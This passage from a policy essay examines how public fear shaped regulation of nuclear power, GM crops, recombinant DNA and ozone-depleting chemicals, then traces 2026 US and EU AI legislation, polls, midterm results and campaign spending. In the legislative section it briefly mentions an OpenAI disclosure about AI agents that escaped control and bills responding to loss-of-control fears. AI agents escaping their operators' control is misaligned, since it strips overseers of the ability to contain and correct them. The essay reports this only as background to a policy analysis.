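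The economics of nuclear power had changed. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year in the 1960s, but by only around 3% a year after the oil shocks. By 1975 American utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak times, although they normally aimed for 15 to 20%. Interest rates then reached about 20%, which made it extremely expensive to finance a project that takes years to earn anything. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), the Atomic Energy Commission projected in 1974 that by 2016 the country would need as much electricity as 3,000 large reactors could generate, but about 500 would have been enough.

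Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules made after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed some plants. They doubt that anyone can divide the blame exactly, and they think some tightening was justified, since this was arguably the worst reactor accident the United States had ever had. The accident probably made recovery harder for an industry already in serious trouble.

### What Chernobyl changed

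The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. Scientific American reports estimates of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years. It also reports that about 20 new reactors a year came online worldwide in the 15 years before the accident, and that five years after it, the number was down to four a year.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the accident. A reactor due to open in 1991 would normally have been under construction by 1986, so much of the fall reflects earlier decisions. The number of reactors that companies began to build is a better measure. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) examines this for 31 countries and finds that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, while Three Mile Island did not. Chernobyl's effect later wore off in some regions. The link between public opinion and policy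 is unusually direct in Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and all the country's reactors had closed by 1990.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) examines who made use of the fear of nuclear power after Chernobyl. The slowdown in nuclear power after 1986 was concentrated in democracies, where voters and lobbyists have more influence. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after the accident, and members who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues. The fear was genuine,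 but people with a commercial reason to spread it helped turn it into policy.

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the decline in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States, because countries burned more fossil fuel. They warn against taking the number literally, and the American figure looks especially doubtful. Companies there had ordered no reactors for eight years before Chernobyl, so the accident could only have kept orders from resuming. The estimate also leaves out meltdowns that might have happened if more reactors had been built.

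They also found that countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates because they built few new ones, and that old reactors have more accidents. Fear of nuclear power may therefore have made it more dangerous for people living near reactors.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster, although it is the standard example of a government that did so in a panic. The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* traces mass opposition back to the 1970s, well before Chernobyl. The movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998. That government banned new reactors and planned to close the existing ones by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi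 plant in Japan on March 11, 2011, about 250,000 people marched in Germany, the Greens won a state election, and Merkel went back to the earlier date, which brought the end of German nuclear power forward by a decade or more. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and the last three in April 2023.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated that closing the reactors cost about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) noted that this meant 1,100 extra deaths a year. Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and estimated that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.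 In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

Other estimates vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts the avoidable deaths at 5,800 in total. WePlanet (2026), which campaigns for nuclear power, puts them at 24,000, assuming that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the lost electricity.

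Graichen and Hein (2021) dispute that assumption in *10 years after Fukushima*. Between 2010 and 2020, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours, while its annual output from renewables rose by 150. This does not refute the cost estimates because, as Graichen and Hein concede, Germany could have burned less coal if it had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors. Their better argument is that Germany might not have built renewables so quickly if it had kept its reactors. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that the results hold even after allowing for some faster growth in renewables, but nobody can observe what German governments would have done without the closures.

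The dispute is also about more than deaths. German campaigners distrusted concentrated power, feared the spread of nuclear weapons and objected to producing waste that no community would agree to store. Kahan and Slovic had these kinds of values in mind. Still, some of the support for the phase-out probably came from not knowing the harm it did. In 2015, 81% of Germans backed it, and Deschenes points out that a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. Opinion later shifted, but too late to change the outcome. In 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 78% wanted to keep the remaining reactors open a little longer. By 2024, a slight majority thought Germany had closed them too early, but investors had no interest in returning to nuclear power.

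Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and began restarting them in 2015. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power, and that people there used less electricity and were more likely to die in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, and more than 2,000 people died from the effects of the evacuation.

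The Japanese estimate holds only if prices were the main thing that changed differently across regions, but officials were also urging people to save electricity. The estimate also doesn't show that Japan should have kept every reactor running. Japan had just found its safety rules inadequate, so it had good reason to inspect its other plants, and it could have helped people pay for heating in the meantime.

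Governments that regret having been too afraid of a technology can relax its safety rules too much. Forty years after Chernobyl, nuclear power is reviving. Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte (2026) say in *More countries are turning to nuclear power* that war in the Middle East has given the trend a big boost. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* describes American proposals that would let some companies build reactors without thick containment structures if they can show on paper that the design is safe. The physicist Edwin Lyman objects that American regulators once criticized the Soviet Union for similar flaws.

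### Genetically modified crops

Europe and the United States received similar scientific advice about genetically modified (GM) crops but responded in nearly opposite ways. A 2010 European Commission review of 130 research projects concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventional ones. In 2016, the US National Academies found no good evidence that they were less safe to eat than conventional crops. More than 90% of American maize and soybeans are now genetically modified, while European farmers grow a single GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

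Existing law explains part of the difference. In 1990 the European Union decided that genetic modification itself was a reason for review. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided that most foods from GM plants needed no special approval, because it judged the food rather than the method breeders had used.

Timing widened the difference between America and Europe. The first big shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe in the autumn of 1996, a few months after Britain admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Officials had just lost the public's trust when they said the new food was safe. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were already campaigning against it, and supermarkets soon found it easier to drop GM ingredients than to defend them. American farmers and seed companies had a lot of money at stake in the new crops, whereas few European businesses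 did.

European opponents could also stop approvals of GM crops more easily, because these needed the support of national governments. In June 1999 five of those governments announced that they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. An American opponent would have had to persuade Congress or a federal agency that had already decided its position. In 2000, a GM maize approved in the United States only for animal feed turned up in taco shells. The scare got plenty of news coverage and companies recalled hundreds of products, but the general policy stayed in place.

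Europe replaced its freeze with strict rules on labeling and tracing. Since 2015 it has let each country ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. In December 2025, nearly 30 years after the first soybeans arrived, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers probably lost less than these averages suggest. The harm may have been greater elsewhere. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a severe food shortage, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe. Defenders of the European rules reply that people also objected to corporate control of seeds and wanted to choose what they ate. Labels give them that choice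 but a ban on growing the crop does not, and Europe still imports large quantities of GM soybeans for its farm animals.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists were the first to fear recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from tumor viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

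In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The precautions were both physical, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms, and biological, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

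The wider public became alarmed only after this. That summer Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, and the city suspended the riskier experiments for several months. A panel of residents with no stake in the research recommended letting it go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

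By then the evidence was becoming more reassuring. In one test, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The rules were easier to loosen than Europe's crop laws because the NIH could revise them without a legislative vote. Researchers could also safely test the feared outcome within a few years, and the scientists who had raised the alarm were free to say they had been too worried.

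People often hold up Asilomar as a model, but James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole exercise had been unnecessary. Others complain that the organizers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. There has been no known disaster, but that could be because the precautions worked or because they were never needed. The mouse experiment suggests that at least one of the original fears was exaggerated. The scientists had less to lose than today's AI researchers, since few of them worked for companies that depended on the technique.

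### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. In Kim Witte's terms, the fear had an easy and effective remedy, since a pump or roll-on deodorant worked just as well.

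Public interest then faded while other uses of CFCs grew. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Later agreements required a full phase-out and paid poorer countries to comply. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes.

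Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. A UN scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Scientists could measure the fall in chlorine and calculate what would have happened without the treaty, whereas it was hard to tell how much the repairs for the year 2000 bug had prevented. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that, without the treaty, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

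Fear helped start the push to restrict CFCs, but the remedy was unusually manageable. Only a few companies made CFCs, scientists could test how the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and substitutes such as roll-on deodorant were affordable. A government worried about superintelligence has no similarly simple substitute.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Who was afraid | What changed | How long it lasted | Later judgment |
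|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nearby residents, then much of the public | Stricter safety rules and slower construction | Decades; now loosening | Some rules justified; costs and weak demand mattered more |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Fukushima, 2011, after decades of protest | A large public movement | Closure of all reactors | Still in force | Disputed; most cost estimates are unfavorable |
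| GM crops, Europe | Soybean imports soon after mad cow disease, 1996 | Shoppers and environmental groups | Six-year freeze, then labels and national bans | Nearly 30 years; now easing for gene editing | Health fears not borne out; other objections remain |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Scientists' own letter, 1974 | Researchers first, the public later | Pause, then graded safety rules | Strictest rules lasted about five years | Mostly praised; some call it needless |
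| CFCs, worldwide | Calculation in 1974, ozone hole in 1985 | Scientists, then consumers | Ban on most sprays, then a global phase-out | Still in force | Widely judged right |

The table fits the idea that fear works best when rules are easy to revise and a cheap substitute exists, but five cases can't prove it. They differ in too many ways, and all of them are famous because policy changed after people became afraid. The table has no row for radiation from mobile phones, which worried many people without leading to major restrictions, or for leaded gasoline, which did enormous harm for decades while most people didn't fear it. Choosing different examples could make public fear look either wise or foolish.

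James Hammitt and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2005 by choosing cases at random. They listed nearly 3,000 risks, drew 100 of them, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each one from 1970 to 2004. On average, neither was stricter. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but among the risks where relative strictness changed, the direction varied. The gap was much smaller than the example of GM crops would suggest. The study didn't measure fear, so it can't show how often fear led to regulation.

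More direct evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1987 about 75 of its senior staff ranked 31 environmental problems by how much harm they did, and found that the agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the staff's own ranking. Relative to the risks they posed, hazardous waste sites received a lot of attention and radon in houses received little. James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi later examined 150 waste sites in the national cleanup program and calculated that the first 5% of the spending accounted for more than 99% of the cancer cases prevented. Public pressure is a likely reason for the other 95% of the spending, although the law Congress had written also gave officials little reason to stop.

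## How fear of AI reaches lawmakers

Most Americans want rules for AI even if the rules slow it down. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. The poll also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed the standards.

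The poll question's wording made it easy to agree. The only drawback it mentioned was slower development, which many people would welcome, and it left out higher prices, delayed medicines and competition with China. People can also want safety standards without fearing extinction. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 13% of respondents, or about half of those who weren't concerned, supported the standards anyway.

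### Stop, slow down or carry on

Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. In POLITICO's mid-month poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits, The Express Tribune reported.

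Support for a halt looks much higher in POLITICO's poll than in Quinnipiac's, but people who only wanted AI to slow down had to tell POLITICO they preferred pausing, continuing or neither. If everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would have told POLITICO "pause", about two in five of those who preferred to slow down would also have had to choose "pause" to produce POLITICO's 48%. CBS News summed up its September poll by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, which people can believe without wanting a law about it.

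Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58% wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's. But 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 16% of them saw that risk and didn't back a pause. The same was true of at least 12% of Harris voters.

### What has become law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the dangers of the most advanced AI, but some states had. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) points to California's SB 53, which has applied since January; New York's RAISE Act; and an Illinois law that is the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies.

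Campaign groups helped bring about the California law. One of them, Encode, sponsored the bill and was still pressing Congress for stricter rules in 2026. The alarm of September 2026 can't explain the law, because the governor had signed it a year earlier.

### Where the federal bills came from

Work on the FRONTIER Act appears to have begun before OpenAI's frightening disclosure about its escaped agents, though the bill's timing makes it look like a reaction. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after the disclosure, but they had developed it as part of a larger package, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft of that package ran to nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), and could not have been written in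 two days.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had dismissed AI's risks to national security for months, but their statements and actions changed greatly after the announcement. If Bullock is right, officials' fear of cyberattacks did more to make legislation likely than the public's fear of extinction.

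Public attention peaked in September but led to no votes. A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Senate had no timetable for voting on John Kennedy's kill switch bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

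Organized groups used the attention to push for new laws. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, published by ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least 17 other organizations cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". They called the danger "plausibly existential" and asked for binding government standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. People with very different worries could support these demands, and the signers included AI safety groups as well as Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology.

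By December, three bills contained much of what was requested in the letter. The table draws on Trahan's account of her own bill and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent evaluators with access inside the largest companies | Order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk |
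| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organizations | Refuse permission to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised version is stricter, and Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the earlier one, has not formally joined it.

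The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the extinction argument. It would let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would address the fear of a loop in which each AI builds a better one. People concerned only about electricity bills would not need this power, so specialists' fear of losing control must have influenced the draft. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, but the regulator could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

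The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, has the most direct connection with fear of extinction. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. But the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence had called for a prohibition 11 months earlier, before the alarm, so campaigners had a demand ready when the issue got attention. A November article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objected that the ban would cover far more than future systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

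In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and on-site evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The government could block risky training. Amodei had feared AI catastrophe for years, so fear alone doesn't explain the timing. In October, POLITICO had published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and safety advocates had attacked it, so the company also needed to repair its reputation.

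### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. It described AI as a newly prominent issue. It named lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as concerns that candidates of both parties had campaigned on, but did not name extinction.

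Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters range from almost nothing to a majority.

| Poll | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Named AI or data centers, in their own words, as the most important issue for their vote | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Said AI drove their vote more than other issues did | 1% |
| NBC News, October | Called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
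| NBC News exit poll | Said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

These results can all be right. A voter can call six issues major factors but only one the most important, and an interviewer who names data centers reminds people of them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that safety groups insisted before the vote that AI would sway voters, while industry-backed groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's wins.

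Voters' opposition to data centers is much harder to dispute. They sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers (Newton, *The AI backlash needs a plan*, 2026). The Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia took similarly hard lines in their platforms (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Big majorities of voters opposed building a data center in their own community (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

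But voters had a more immediate reason than superintelligence to dislike data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says their main concern was the effect on electricity prices, part of the wider anger about the cost of living. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek discussion that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling may make the extinction argument easier to believe, but a person could have it without ever having heard the argument.

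Advertising is little help in measuring the effect. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, so that the ads no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try a new message, in which case those who ran the ads would have done worse anyway.

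### What the campaign money shows

Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that want stricter rules or less power for AI companies spent $44.4 million. Both sides took money from AI companies or their leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a rival network.

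The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to the AI industry saw all 11 of their targets lose, though these were ten people because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The results don't prove that fear of AI decides elections, because nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of the national swing to Democrats.

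Public First supported candidates of both parties. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that its support wasn't decisive. The network may still have won them some votes, since nobody knows how they would have done without it. But party mattered more to these results than a candidate's position on AI safety.

### Whose fear counted

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a middle position, suggesting that AI was connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

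The evidence suggests that researchers and campaigners who fear losing control of AI supplied many of the ideas in the bills, while voters angry about prices, jobs and data centers helped elect the lawmakers who may pass them. Trahan raises both kinds of concern. She wants to turn a consensus on catastrophic risk into law, and she tells readers that Americans want to know whether their jobs will still exist in five years.

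The link between public fear and these bills is an inference from their timing and content. Trahan says she revised FRONTIER after months of feedback and because the technology's risks were changing, but this is weak evidence because legislators usually describe their bills as answers to public demand. Congress has not held a full vote on any of the three bills, so nobody can show that fear of extinction changed how a member voted. A vote in 2027 would allow a better test, because researchers could compare members of the same party whose districts differ in fear of extinction but have similar electricity prices and plans for data centers. If members from more fearful districts supported the bill more often, public fear would be a more likely cause of their support.

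Fear may also have effects without a new law. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, with hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Fear of losing to China

Supporters of rapid AI development fear that strict rules would let China take the lead. As with human extinction, the outcome is easy to picture, experts disagree about its likelihood, and a country that waits for proof may act too late.

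Fear of losing America's lead in AI has already affected policy. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and senators removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill, and when that failed it ordered the Justice Department to go after states that had passed AI protections. Trahan says the administration consistently argued that any safeguard, even a basic transparency rule, would surrender that lead. Trump gave the same reason for resisting September's calls for a slowdown.

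Public dislike of AI has itself become part of this fear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* calls it "strategically risky" that Americans dislike the technology most important to their economic and military strength.

Trahan considers the China argument debunked, because California has had its law since January and is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. That is good evidence against the claim that any rule would be ruinous. It is weaker evidence about licensing or limits on the growth of capabilities, which would slow companies far more than California's law does. The law has also been in effect for less than a year, which is a short test.

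A calculation shows how the two fears interact. Suppose a government gains 20 from racing, either by pulling ahead of a rival that has slowed down or by keeping up with one that hasn't, and would lose 1,000 in an AI catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile if it adds less than two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because 2% of 1,000 is 20. If two governments each think their own racing adds one point, both will race. Neither gets ahead, the chance of catastrophe rises by two points, and each ends up 20 worse off than if both had slowed down.

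A government that thought racing added five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would slow down whatever its rival did. Two officials who are equally worried about China can therefore want opposite policies if they disagree about how much risk racing adds, which nobody can measure. In the first case, an agreement with the rival would help both sides, provided that each could check the other's compliance.

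### A president who dismisses the warnings

President Trump's dismissal of the extinction warnings matters because he can veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. By WilmerHale's count, that would take 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favor. Ending a filibuster, a delaying tactic, takes 60 Senate votes and would require only five Republican senators.

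Hashim, whose newsletter Transformer favors strict rules, still expects a law stronger than the July version of FRONTIER in early 2027. He thinks that Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. He admits that Trump is unpredictable.

The administration has acted on dangers short of extinction. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A president can reject the claim that AI will kill everyone and still want new models tested for the ability to break into a bank. But a later president could reverse rules that rest on executive policy more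 easily than a law.

### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Leading the Future's backers also believe that regulation entrenches the leading companies.

The economic argument is sound when a law covers small companies as well as large ones. If audits and the staff to handle them cost $20 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of its revenue on them. For Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, the cost would be barely noticeable. But a law can exempt small companies. The evaluators in Trahan's bill would work inside the largest AI companies, so a start-up would avoid that expense until it had grown.

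Weak rules can protect a large company too. Hashim (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked draft would arguably have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could have prevented stronger laws. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. Hashim and Sacks suspect Anthropic of the same motive, but Hashim objects that its proposals are too weak, while Sacks objects that they are self-serving restrictions.

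Legislators can't tell from an executive's motives whether a rule is good. In POLITICO's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Sincere executives may still prefer the rules that cost their companies least. Legislators can judge a proposal by what it would require, who would pay and whether independent experts think it would catch a dangerous model.

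### Europe's delay

Public concern doesn't always bring faster rules, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later rushed to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Many of the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026.

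Instead, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. OpenAI had disclosed the incident six days earlier, too late for it to have influenced the text. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China. CSIS describes a similar shift at international AI meetings, from safety toward investment and adoption.

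Europeans cared about AI's dangers. In a survey by Brauner and colleagues, German respondents ranked human control first among the aims of AI governance. But that general preference gave officials no reason to keep a particular deadline for specific duties.

The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026. This harm had identifiable victims and few companies would openly defend the product, so legislators could act on it quickly while postponing rules on other dangers.

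The delay is poor evidence about fear of extinction, because the postponed duties mainly concern everyday uses of AI. For example, people whose job applications are rejected by an AI system must wait 16 months longer for the act's protection. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the delay made little difference to Europeans who fear superintelligence.
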